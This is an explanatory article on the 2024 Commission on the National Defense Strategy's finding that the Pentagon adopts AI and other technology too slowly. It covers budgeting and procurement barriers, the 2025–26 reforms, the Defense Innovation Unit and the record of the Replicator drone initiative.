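# The Commission on the National Defense Strategy on the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI and emerging technology

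## The Commission and its finding on technology

In July 2024 the Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024) reported to Congress and the President that the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) adopts new technology too slowly to deter China. The commission wrote that the department is operating "at the speed of bureaucracy when the threat is approaching wartime urgency." Congressional leaders had chosen the bipartisan commission's eight national security specialists to review the 2022 National Defense Strategy (NDS), the Pentagon's periodic statement of threats and priorities. In that strategy the Pentagon named China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which it measures US forces.

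The Commission criticizes the Pentagon for slow innovation adoption, which means getting existing technology into regular military use. It borrowed the point from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that concluded in 2018 that the department was innovative enough but had trouble adopting what others had invented. About four pages of the Commission's report discuss technology adoption. Most of the rest concerns the size of the force, the weakness of the defense industry and the need for more money.

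### Mandate, members and hearings

Congress created the Commission in section 1095 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, the annual law that sets defense policy. Eight congressional leaders, four from each chamber and split evenly between the parties, each appointed one member from private life. Congress asked the members to review the strategy's assumptions, missions, investments, force structure and risks, and allowed them up to $5 million. Congress listed ten items for the report to contain, none of which explicitly mentions technology adoption. The nearest item concerns "new and innovative operational concepts", meaning new ways of fighting, though the last item let the commissioners add whatever they thought appropriate.

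Jane Harman, a Democrat who served nine terms in the House, chaired the Commission. The vice chair was Eric Edelman, a retired ambassador who ran Pentagon policy under George W. Bush. The other six were:

- Jack Keane, a retired four-star Army general
- Thomas Mahnken, president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank
- Mara Rudman, a national security official under Presidents Clinton and Obama
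- Mariah Sixkiller, a former congressional aide and Microsoft manager
- Alissa Starzak, a former general counsel of the Army who heads public policy at the internet company Cloudflare
- Roger Zakheim, a former counsel to the House Armed Services Committee who directs the Reagan Foundation's Washington office

The eight members of the Commission on the National Defense Strategy started work in April 2023. Congress first gave them one year, then extended it to two, and the Commission listed 26 November 2024 as the deadline on its website. They finished about four months early, and all eight endorsed every conclusion.

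At the Senate hearing on 30 July 2024, Chairman Jack Reed said the commissioners broadly accepted the strategy's objectives but had concluded that the Pentagon was not adapting at the speed or scale it needed to meet them (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Findings and Recommendations of the Commission on the National Defense Strategy*, 2026). Harman was blunter in the House on 18 September. Harman, who had been in Kyiv the week before, told members that the whole system, "and the Pentagon in particular", was "risk averse and slow to act", while Ukraine and Russia were innovating on the battlefield in weeks (House Armed Services Committee, *The Findings and Recommendations of the Commission on the National Defense Strategy*, 2026).

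### How the commissioners reached the finding

The Commission gathered its evidence mostly by talking to people, and Harman told the House Armed Services Committee that it had held 92 meetings. The published list of those who appeared includes five current or former defense secretaries, the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force, senior commanders, and ministers from Ukraine. It also includes people from Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, and from newer suppliers such as SpaceX, the data-software firm Palantir, and Shield AI, which makes software for autonomous aircraft. Nobody on the list came from a company whose main business was building general-purpose AI models.

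The Commission also drew on staff meetings, document reviews and travel in the US and abroad. RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the government, supplied analysis and editing. The commissioners acknowledged that they relied heavily on earlier reports for the topic of technology. Several bodies had already documented the Pentagon's slow adoption of new technology, and the commissioners recommended that the Secretary of Defense set up a team to turn the existing recommendations into a plan.

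The finding is a judgment by experienced people who listened to other experienced people, many of whom run or have run the system in question. It carries some weight because officials do not often volunteer that their own department is too slow. But the Commission did not measure how long the Pentagon takes to adopt a technology, compare that time with China's, or set a target for it. It also acknowledged that it made no detailed study of how the Pentagon is organized and lacked the resources for a full analysis of force structure, the mix of units and equipment that makes up the military.

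### The warning of 2018

In 2018 an earlier commission created by Congress, with Edelman as co-chair, reviewed that year's defense strategy and warned that US military superiority had "eroded to a dangerous degree". It asked for defense budgets to grow 3 to 5 percent a year above inflation and faulted the military for a lack of new thinking about how to fight China and Russia. The 2024 commissioners judged that the situation had since got worse and that the government had not adopted many of the earlier recommendations.

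Half of the commissioners had sat on the 2018 panel: Edelman, Keane, Mahnken and Zakheim. Edelman had also served on the reviews of 2010 and 2014, and told the House Armed Services Committee that this made him "a recidivist". Because of this overlap, the members remembered earlier advice that had no effect, but their second warning is not an independent check on the first. Two other veterans of the 2018 panel, Kathleen Hicks and Michael McCord, had meanwhile become the Pentagon's deputy secretary and its chief financial officer, and both appeared before the new Commission. Having two people who shared the diagnosis in top jobs at the department had evidently not been enough to fix the problem.

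### Ties to industry

The members' biographies, printed in the Commission's appendix, show several ties to companies that sell to the government. Sixkiller managed strategic defense affairs at Microsoft until 2023, then joined Hakluyt, an advisory firm. Starzak worked for Cloudflare while serving on the Commission. Zakheim sat on the board of Marvel Government Solutions. Four of the eight members also had ties to the think tank CSBA. Mahnken ran it, Edelman was a counselor there, Keane sat on its board, and Zakheim sat on its advisory council.

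Responsible Statecraft's *Foxes watching the hen house?* (2023) criticized the commission's membership in January 2023, within weeks of the appointments and a year and a half before the report. It counted six of the eight members as having financial ties to government or defense contractors. Harman sat on the board of Iridium, a satellite company with a seven-year Pentagon contract worth $738.5 million. The company paid Harman $180,000 in 2021, and Harman's shares were worth about $3 million. Keane received about $211,000 in a year from IronNet, a cybersecurity firm. Large weapons makers helped fund both CSBA and the Reagan Foundation, and the foundation's donors also included Palantir and Anduril, two newer defense technology companies. Mark Thompson, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told the magazine that the commissioners had "a vested interest in spending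 more".

A spokesperson for the Senate committee replied that the members had long records of ethical public service and had committed to following all government ethics policies. Iridium said its directors followed its code of conduct and the rules on dealing with the government. Cloudflare said Starzak's role complied with company and government policies. Microsoft declined to comment, and Responsible Statecraft got no answer from IronNet, CSBA or the Reagan Foundation. The Commission did not mention Harman's seat at Iridium or Keane's at IronNet in its July 2024 biographies, so it is unclear whether they still held those seats.

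The objection applies more to the call for money than to the finding about speed. People with no obvious stake in a larger budget had also concluded that the Pentagon moved too slowly. In the 2022 strategy, the Pentagon itself called its system for buying equipment too slow. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist whom the commissioners interviewed and quoted, likened extra defense spending to tuning the engine of a fine car that has two flat tires. The objection has more force against the remedy, because buying more from commercial technology firms would benefit some companies of the kind that employed commissioners or funded their institutions.

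### The argument about technology

The Commission's reasoning starts from the fact that private companies now develop most of the technologies the Pentagon considers vital to national security. Of the 14 on the Pentagon's list, the Commission counts only three as specific to defense: directed energy (lasers and similar weapons), hypersonic missiles, and a combined category of sensing and cyber. Private companies do most of the research in the other eleven and bring the products into use. US defense spending made up about 36 percent of the world's research and development in 1960 and about 3 percent in 2019. The Pentagon's research spending has risen over time, but the share fell because everyone else's spending rose much faster.

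The US military has no exclusive access to commercial technology, so the advantage goes to whoever uses it first and in quantity. The commissioners wrote that China was incorporating new technology at an accelerating pace, and that the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships in the Red Sea, had used modern drones to strategic effect with few resources.

The Pentagon formed its habits over decades when its leaders could assume that US forces had better technology than anyone else. They could spend many years on a small number of very advanced systems, tolerate little risk, and buy from a closed group of defense companies. That group was still fairly closed in 2023, when firms backed by venture capital won less than 1 percent of $411 billion in Pentagon contracts. The commissioners therefore concluded that the department must develop, adopt and update technology faster,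 in larger quantities and at a price it can sustain.

Most of the argument holds together, but the step from commercial leadership in a field to commercial products in a war needs the most care. A company can lead the world in batteries or software without making anything that survives jamming, salt water and rough handling. The commissioners conceded that some military uses demand more reliability than civilian ones, but they still wanted a broad review of the rules that keep commercial products out. The argument also shows only that the Pentagon should move faster, not how much risk of buying the wrong thing it should accept to save a given number of months.

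### What the commissioners wrote about AI

The Commission's report contains very little about AI. Its summary lists "AI-enabled capabilities" among the technologies that the war in Ukraine had shown the military must integrate quickly with older systems, along with swarms of attritable systems (cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them), hypersonic weapons and electronic warfare. In the chapter on innovation, the commissioners wrote that new operational concepts must incorporate AI and autonomous systems because these are fundamentally changing warfare. In the chapter on personnel, they urged the Pentagon to keep civilians with AI skills by offering competitive pay and flexible work. A footnote quotes the then commerce secretary on demands for tighter export controls on AI.

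The Commission did not give AI its own chapter, made no recommendations specific to AI beyond these, and did not measure how much AI the Pentagon was using or how fast that was changing. It is therefore an inference to say the Commission found that the Pentagon is slow to adopt AI. The inference is reasonable, since AI is clearly a technology that private firms lead and rivals can also obtain, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

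At the House Armed Services Committee hearing, Edelman listed autonomy and AI among the things now shaping combat in Ukraine and the Middle East. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that an enemy could jam all of them. Edelman answered that the military needs systems it can reprogram faster than the enemy can adapt. Harman said that future systems would be much more software and much less hardware, and that the Pentagon was still "too much of a hardware store".

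### Who decides what the military buys

No one at the Pentagon can decide alone to adopt a new technology. The services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) buy most of their own equipment. The Secretary of Defense and the Secretary's staff set strategy and review the services' budgets. Congress authorizes and funds programs, and it can block a service from retiring old equipment.

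Even when a company has a working surveillance drone, a military service normally must first decide that it needs one and write a requirement, the formal statement of what the new system must do. The service then has to fit the drone into its budget request, usually at the expense of something else. The Secretary's office has to keep it in the department's budget, and Congress has to fund it. Only then can the service sign a contract to buy the drone in quantity.

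A drone that gets through all this becomes a program of record, meaning it has its own approved requirement and line in the defense budget. Suppliers want that status because it brings money year after year. The Commission regarded large programs of record as part of the problem because they are inflexible and tie the development and updating of a system to a few companies.

The division of roles leaves gaps that nobody is responsible for filling. The commissioners wrote in 2024 that a council of senior officers could identify and rank needs shared by several services, but could not make any service spend money on them. Robert Gates, defense secretary under Presidents Bush and Obama, faced a similar problem during the Iraq war with trucks armored against roadside bombs. The commissioners quoted his recollection that no senior official had wanted to pay for the trucks. The Army and Marine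 Corps were saving their money for the vehicle they planned to buy in the long term.

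## Where new technology gets stuck in the Pentagon's buying system

Suppose a company sells software that lets a small drone steer by its camera when an enemy jams satellite navigation. Commercial operators already fly with it, and an Army unit that expects jamming wants it. Most of the barriers listed by the Commission on the National Defense Strategy would arise at identifiable steps in the Pentagon's process for buying this software, though the commission did not trace any single product through that process.

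### Writing the requirement

The Army first has to write down what it needs, and the commissioners thought the services do this in far too much technical detail. A requirement for the drone software might name the camera, processor and map format, most likely the ones a current supplier uses. A company with a better method would then be ineligible before anyone had tested its product.

Army officials may also be unable to tell the company much about the problem. If the details of the enemy's jamming are secret, its engineers need security clearances to hear them. Recent reforms have shortened the average wait for a clearance, but the commissioners wrote that the cost and delay still put smaller and newer suppliers at a disadvantage. They gave no figure for the wait, so we can't tell how much of the total delay it explains.

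### Waiting for the money

The Army then needs money in the right budget line, and waiting for it can take more than a year and a half. The executive branch is supposed to send Congress a budget by the first Monday in February for the fiscal year that starts in October. If the company demonstrates its software in March 2027, it has missed that year's request. The next request goes to Congress in February 2028, so the money arrives in October 2028 at the earliest, 19 months after the demonstration. A program manager with spare money could start sooner, but the Commission listed inflexible budget lines among the barriers to doing so.

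Congress also usually passes the budget late. In the meantime it relies on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps the government funded but typically bars new programs and higher production rates. The Pentagon started 14 of the 15 fiscal years from 2010 to 2024 under one. The Commission put the total at 1,793 days, or about 120 days a year. An average delay would push the drone software from October 2028 to the end of January 2029. By this rough estimate, the late budget causes about four months of the 23-month wait, and the ordinary budget cycle causes the rest.

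The 1,793 days measure how long the law barred new programs, but not how many programs it delayed. The Pentagon has learned to plan around temporary funding, and the Army might avoid the ban by buying the software as an upgrade to a drone it already owns. The financial effects are a little more informative. In the four years for which the Pentagon reported them, continuing resolutions tied up $37.8 billion by keeping money in programs that no longer needed it or preventing new ones from starting. The executive branch is partly to blame, since it had sent its budget on time only once since fiscal 2012.

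### Displacing what is already there

Even when new software is funded, it has to displace an existing program. The commissioners listed the advantages such a program has: a long relationship with the supplier, equipment that troops know how to use, proprietary technology, political support, and the fear that switching will leave a temporary gap. Congress often blocks the services from retiring old weapons.

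Procurement officials have little reason to take on that fight. According to the Commission, they feel pressure to prevent cost overruns whatever happens to the schedule. An official who buys the drone software is in trouble if it goes over budget, but probably not if he keeps the old system and units lose drones to jamming.

The tiny share of contracts that went to venture-backed firms in fiscal 2023 fits this account, but it measures who sells to the Pentagon rather than how fast new technology arrives. If a large contractor licensed the drone software and delivered it inside a bigger system within a year, the share would barely change. The share could also rise even if every contract took as long as before.

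The last gap is between a successful trial and purchase in quantity. The Pentagon has dozens of offices that look for and test new technology, most of them outside the main buying channels, and the commissioners found that these offices struggle to get products made at scale. After a trial of a product such as drone software, someone, usually a military service, has to pay for it every year and work it into operations.

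### The remedies

The Commission wanted the services to state the capability they need and leave the design to companies. For example, the Army would ask for a drone that can fly 20 kilometers through jamming and get within 50 meters of its target, and companies would propose designs. The commissioners also favored open modular standards, published rules for how parts connect. With these, the Army could replace the navigation software without replacing the drone and buy the next version from another company.

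The commission backed a proposal from an earlier commission on Pentagon budgeting that continuing resolutions should permit new programs and higher production rates under defined criteria. Congress had already taken a small step toward this in the fiscal 2024 authorization act, which lets the services start some programs early in response to new threats or technologies. The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to end failing programs sooner, and suggested that a service might keep the money it saves by doing so.

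These remedies address the problems the commissioners identified, but they depend on testing and incentives, which the commissioners said less about. Testing matters more when a requirement describes a result, because the Army can no longer check a product against a design and has to find out whether it works. Ending programs early works only if officials aren't punished for having started them. The commissioners called for new incentives but gave little detail on how to create them.

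### Whether more money would help

RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr wrote that the biggest barrier is arguably "a crushing bureaucratic managerialism" rather than spending. The Commission quoted him to support its own criticism of the Pentagon, but still concluded that bigger budgets were essential. It reasoned that decades of reviews had found no feasible set of reforms that would free enough money quickly enough. The Pentagon had been proposing about $5 billion in savings a year, well under 1 percent of its $850 billion budget, and Congress often approved less.

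That answer shows that reform cannot pay for a larger force, but not that the existing system would spend extra money well, which Mazarr doubted. Much may depend on what the money is for. Shipyards and munitions plants are expensive however well the Pentagon is run, whereas the drone software is cheap, and the size of the total budget doesn't cause the delay at any of the steps above. On technology adoption, Mazarr's argument is stronger, except that the Pentagon does need to pay for more testers and AI specialists. The commissioners partly conceded this when they warned against spreading new money around the whole defense bureaucracy.

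### What the Pentagon changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has since adopted a good part of this agenda, though not necessarily because of the Commission. President Trump signed an executive order to streamline acquisition in April 2025. That August the Pentagon ordered an end to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process through which senior officers had reviewed the services' requirements. In November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began a department-wide acquisition reform, as Air & Space Forces Magazine (2026) reported. In the same month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cut its list of critical technologies to six. The Commission's statement that private firms led in 11 of 14 therefore describes a list that no longer stands. (The magazine put the old list at 12.)

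Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went furthest. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes its two main tools: a Barrier Removal Board that can waive the Pentagon's own rules on testing, contracting and hiring, and a requirement that the department adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. Congress had passed the authorization act for fiscal 2026 in December 2025.

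The board can waive only rules that are not in statute, so it cannot lift a continuing resolution's ban on new programs. Hegseth also gave Michael authority over the Pentagon's innovation offices, but the services still control their own research money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned in February 2026 that Michael had little guarantee that the services' projects matched the department's priorities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon's Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026).

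The Pentagon also moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) under Michael in August 2025. The office had previously reported to the deputy secretary, and some analysts feared the move would reduce its influence. Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let the office work much more quickly.

There is little evidence yet of any measured effect from the reforms. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a comparison of how long products took to reach troops before and after them. It set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August that the Pentagon had missed that deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

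### How far AI has reached operations

In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry report that the command used it to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. On 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight.

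The Pentagon had started the Maven project in 2017, and by the time Claude was added, the system already had users and a place in operations. The drone software in the example has neither, so Maven's success is little evidence that the Pentagon could adopt it quickly.

Adoption elsewhere has been mixed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) cites CDAO officials as saying that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February. That figure counts the settings where the Pentagon uses AI, not the number of people who use it. Some uses are clerical. Michael told Fortune (2026) that AI had greatly cut the time it takes to write mandatory reports to Congress. Stanley, a CDAO official, told a 2026 intelligence conference that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go", the defense association AFCEA reported.

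Steckler (2026) similarly argues in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that most military AI still consists of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools made the strikes on Iran faster and more numerous, but in Steckler's view they brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights.

### Barriers beyond the buying system

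Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight bottlenecks and uses autonomous drones as a test case. Steckler agrees with the Commission that decades of military superiority left the Pentagon with entrenched habits and slow political and bureaucratic processes, and that the industrial base has decayed.

Steckler gives more weight to problems that faster buying would not solve. Drones still need a lot of help from their pilots. Building them in huge numbers would require replacements for Chinese components, and those replacements do not yet exist. The military would also have to redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply lines to get the full benefit. Even after buying the navigation software, the Army would have to teach soldiers when to trust it.

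Steckler argues that a major war with China would remove most of the bureaucratic barriers, but that it might then be too late to build the factories and retrain the force. This is a stronger argument for acting early than the Commission's general appeal to urgency, because Steckler identifies which delays a crisis would not end. Like the Commission, Steckler relies on interviews and experience rather than measured delays. Drones are also among the hardest cases, and Steckler accepts that software-only AI tools are simpler to build and spread.

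### Speed against checks

The main objection to the drive for speed is that some of the delay is testing and oversight that AI needs. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon removed them without building the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. A single round of tests could be enough for older military AI, which did one task and stayed fixed, but generative models do many tasks and change constantly. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators may either trust it too much or stop trusting it and work around it.

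Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those rates probably do not describe current models, but the wide range still supports their point that reliability depends heavily on the model and the task, which is a reason to test each use separately. They also criticize a June 2026 presidential memorandum that made reliable and controllable AI one of its four pillars but named no office to ensure it and directed no money to it.

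GAO's October audit of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy, gives some support to this worry. The program's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during that period. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three of the program's ten authorized jobs, and 29 of the program's 64 planned tasks were incomplete in April. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

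GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that four said no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output. GAO said that its survey does not generalize, so the ten cases cannot represent all 378. The audit is good evidence that the oversight program is weak, but it does not show that empty posts and missed meetings have caused any AI system to fail.

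The Pentagon has also cut the office that oversees realistic weapons testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its authorized civilian positions reduced from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, though staffing later partly recovered. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and argued that redundant work in the office was delaying weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented flaws.

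Supporters of faster buying reply that delay also harms troops, who go without equipment that might protect them. Ziller (2026), in *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade*, argues that forces cannot find and strike targets in seconds if they depend on processes that take weeks or months. Supporters usually cite Ukraine as an example. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a 2023 think tank paper, noted that Ukrainian volunteers could field useful military AI software in weeks, while many parts of the Pentagon struggled to do so with far more time and money.

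This argument supports cutting paperwork more strongly than it supports cutting testing. Ukrainian units find out within days whether software works because they use it in combat. A peacetime army has to learn this from trials, which may take longer if the testing office has too few testers. Steckler therefore wants the Pentagon to modernize testing and oversight rather than eliminate them. For the drone software, that would mean test flights through real jamming, repeated after each major update. No testing happens while the software waits for a budget line, so the Army could add those flights and still save most of the 23 months.

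## The Defense Innovation Unit and Replicator as models to scale

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) could try out the drone software without waiting for a new budget line. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, founded DIU in 2015 to buy from commercial technology firms. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy praised DIU and Replicator, a drone initiative that DIU helped run, as evidence that the Pentagon can move quickly. But it called such efforts "the exception rather than the rule" and wanted the rest of the department to catch up.

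### How DIU buys technology

Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler (2025), in *Is Replicator Replicable?*, describe DIU's method. For the drone software it would go roughly like this:

1. DIU writes a short statement of the Army's problem and checks that commercial products could solve it.
2. It posts the problem on its website for about ten days. Companies answer with at most five pages or 15 slides.
3. DIU invites the best bidders to pitch, picks winners and negotiates contracts for prototypes. This usually takes two to three months, but in fiscal 2023 the average rose above six because DIU had more projects than it expected.
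4. If the prototype works, the Army or another part of the Pentagon can buy it in quantity.

DIU signs these contracts under "other transaction" authority, which lets the Pentagon pay for research, prototypes and production outside the government's main purchasing rules. A small firm can then sell to the military without first changing its accounting system to meet government standards.

The software company could therefore have a prototype contract about three months after DIU posted the problem, or seven months in a busy year. The Army would still need money to buy the software in quantity, so the budget delay could still occur after the prototype stage.

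The method suits products that already exist, but a new fighter jet or hypersonic missile needs years of research first. The contracts also contain few standard terms, so officials have to negotiate matters such as patent rights themselves. Haley and colleagues report that the Pentagon has too few people who can do this well.

### DIU's record before Replicator

The Commission credited DIU with more than 80 prototypes, 52 of which had led to products that reached military users, and with attracting more than $30 billion of private investment. It took these figures almost word for word from *DIU 3.0*, a plan that Doug Beck, then DIU's director, published in 2024 through the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

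The figures imply a transition rate of at most 65 percent, which sounds high. By comparison, *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) reports that another Pentagon program for testing new technology passed nine of its first 23 projects to the services. But the two programs may have counted transitions differently, and a high rate can also mean that an office picks easy projects.

The bigger problem is that a transition can be small. Beck conceded that the military had "rarely adopted" DIU's prototypes at a scale that would affect its most important war plans. In fiscal 2022 DIU transitioned 17 projects with combined contract ceilings of $1.3 billion, an average of about $76 million each if the Pentagon spent the full amount. The $30 billion is an even weaker measure of military use, since investors may have backed these firms for their civilian business.

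Beck's plan was meant to fix this. DIU would concentrate on the military's most serious gaps, place staff with commanders, and refuse projects unless a service agreed there would be demand to scale them. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, had already made DIU report directly to him in April 2023. Congress gave DIU $983 million for fiscal 2024. Replicator was the first big test of the new approach.

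### How Replicator worked

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. The aim was to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly for US forces in the Pacific. Hicks also wanted a process that the Pentagon could repeat for other problems, hence the name.

Hicks wrote the 2026 account with Aaron Sherman, the speechwriter who proposed the name Replicator. They say the program did in parallel what the Pentagon usually does in sequence. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and a service each confirm in turn that a system meets an approved need, passing a memo from office to office. For Replicator, the three settled this together on a secure call. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led a steering group that met every quarter, and DIU ran a monthly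 working group beneath it.

Hicks approved the first systems in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement. These steps usually take one to two years. Troops received the first deliveries in May 2024.

The Commission wrote that Replicator deliberately bypassed the services' normal planning and buying without creating a new program of record, which is only partly right. Hicks and Sherman explain that the services nominated many of the systems and ran their own purchases. Senate appropriators wanted this arrangement, and Hicks thought that earlier, fully centralized efforts had changed little in the services' buying offices.

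Replicator couldn't get around Congress's budget process either. Hicks planned to spend about $1 billion over two years, using existing budget lines and money moved from elsewhere. Congress passed the fiscal 2024 budget six months late. The next year it passed no regular defense budget, so the money the Pentagon had requested for Replicator did not arrive on schedule.

### The Commission's verdict

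The Commission thought Replicator had shown that the Pentagon could buy quickly, built trust with Congress and encouraged new suppliers. But it criticized the Pentagon's experiments because they tended to be small and at the margins, leaving the main systems for research and buying unchanged. It said significant change too often required the secretary or deputy secretary to be directly involved, and such personal efforts "cannot possibly scale to all the change needed."

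The commissioners' earlier example was the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle (MRAP), an armored truck that Gates forced through during the Iraq war. The Pentagon bought tens of thousands of them. Hicks and Sherman cite a figure of about 75 percent fewer casualties among troops in MRAPs than in Humvees. GAO attributed the program's speed to proven technology, minimal requirements, and a decision to test, build and deliver the trucks at the same time.

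The MRAP did not change how the Pentagon buys things. A former manager of the program attributed its success to constant support from the top and "an almost unlimited budget", which few other programs can expect. The program also ran during a war, and the trucks used no new technology. Replicator was harder in each of these respects, so it is the better test of whether the Pentagon can move quickly in peacetime.

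The Commission also complained that the number of innovation offices confused both companies and the Pentagon itself. Haley and colleagues put the number at more than 200. DIU was responsible for coordinating them but had brought only 15 to 20 into its group.

The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to identify the mechanisms that worked best, make them easier to use and fund them in proportion to their importance. Each promising project should have an end user, usually a service, that would take responsibility for the mission, build funding and connect the product to operations. They also suggested testing mixed teams of operators, technologists and budget staff as an alternative to traditional program offices. They asked the Pentagon to record Replicator's lessons so that it could repeat the process without the same attention from senior leaders.

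This is sensible advice, but the last part may be too ambitious. If Replicator was fast because the deputy secretary could settle disputes between offices, a written record of its methods won't give the next program manager the same power.

### What Replicator delivered

The Commission published its praise about two months after troops received the first systems and 13 months before Replicator's deadline. The record since then is less impressive.

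T.S. Allen, who directed DIU's drone effort from late 2023 until early summer 2025, said in August 2025 that the team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and had "thousands more on contract" (DefenseScoop, 2025). According to Responsible Statecraft, the Congressional Research Service also put the number at hundreds rather than thousands by the target date that month. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the exact number was classified but seemed to be in the hundreds. These counts may not be independent, since the later ones could be based on Allen's remark.

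Allen nonetheless considered the mission accomplished, according to the headline of *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025). That holds only if drones on order count, but Hicks had promised to field thousands, which requires delivery. Deliveries may have surged after Allen left, a couple of months before the deadline, but they would have had to multiply in a few weeks, so Replicator very probably missed its target.

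Hicks and Sherman write that the effort was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025. They "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough by August, but they write that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since.

The Pentagon has named some of the systems:

| System | What it is | Status before Replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Drone that circles and then dives into its target | On the market since 2020 and in Army use |
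| Altius-600 | Drone that can carry a warhead | Maker announced the armed version in 2022 |
| Ghost-X | Small drone for company-sized Army units | On DIU's list of drones cleared for military use |
| C-100 | Small drone for company-sized Army units | On the same list |

It also named an uncrewed boat for the Navy, an Air Force project called the Enterprise Test Vehicle, and software to let different systems work together. The military therefore already knew most of the aircraft. Replicator's contribution was to order more of them sooner, which fits the Commission's view that the Pentagon's problem is adopting technology rather than inventing it. One former official told Haley and colleagues that the services had treated such projects as "orphans" compared with their ships and fighter jets.

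The quantities of each system are classified, so outsiders can't say exactly which ones fell behind. Hicks and Sherman note that AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, reported shutdowns in early 2025 because of high winds and wildfires in Southern California. They mention this as one possible cause, but add that AeroVironment was only one of several suppliers.

If Replicator's planned $1 billion bought 2,000 to 5,000 systems, they would cost roughly $200,000 to $500,000 each on average, including software and integration. Hicks and Sherman note that Iran, Ukraine and Russia now routinely produce tens of thousands of attritable systems a month. Many of those are much simpler, but even a fully successful Replicator would have produced far fewer. At $500 million a year, it used about 0.06 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

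### Why it moved as fast as it did

Haley and colleagues studied Replicator as master's students at Harvard, and the university's Belfer Center published their study in September 2025. They interviewed 29 people from Congress, the Pentagon, industry and universities and looked at earlier attempts at rapid buying. Harteveldt, one of the students, had worked for DIU's deputy director the previous summer. The study is a good guide to how insiders explain Replicator, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show which factors caused Replicator's results.

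They found four main challenges. Moving money between accounts took up much of DIU's time, because Congress wanted detailed briefings. The services resisted, especially once they learned that they would pay for much of the effort at the expense of other programs. Even expendable drones need repairs and software updates, and because of security rules and poor data links, company technicians had to travel to the drones to install the updates. The Pentagon also had too few places to test drones. It built most of its ranges for crewed aircraft, and rules on radio signals make it hard to practice against jamming.

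DIU could therefore buy the drone software quickly and still leave the Army with something that is hard to test and slow to update.

According to the study, five things helped: direct involvement by senior leaders, lighter requirements, a focus on products that were nearly ready, flexible funding and contracts, and a greater willingness to take risks. Hicks announced Replicator without a formal requirement, and DIU later asked the Joint Staff to find approved requirements that matched it.

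Senior leadership played a part in all the other factors. Interviewees thought the schedule would have been difficult or impossible to meet without Hicks. DIU's main advantages were a short chain of command and backing from the top. It had no legal powers that other offices lacked, so they could use the same contracts now, but they may not get the same results.

Haley and colleagues made six recommendations to DIU:

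- Consult the services and the Joint Staff before choosing the next problem.
- Collect troops' technical feedback in one database that all the services can use.
- Secure a standing budget of at least $500 million a year for Replicator.
- Teach rapid buying methods to staff across the department.
- Share spending data with Congress through common software, to cut down on briefings.
- Consolidate the innovation offices and connect their work to operational needs.

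Hicks and Sherman agree on much of the diagnosis. They too credit leadership from the top, existing technology and parallel approvals, and describe the budget as a constant obstacle. Their five lessons are about setting goals, aligning incentives, leading from the top, staying involved during execution, and communicating well. None covers maintenance or test ranges, where the students' study is more useful. The people who have to keep the drones working face different problems from the stalled approvals that a deputy secretary sees.

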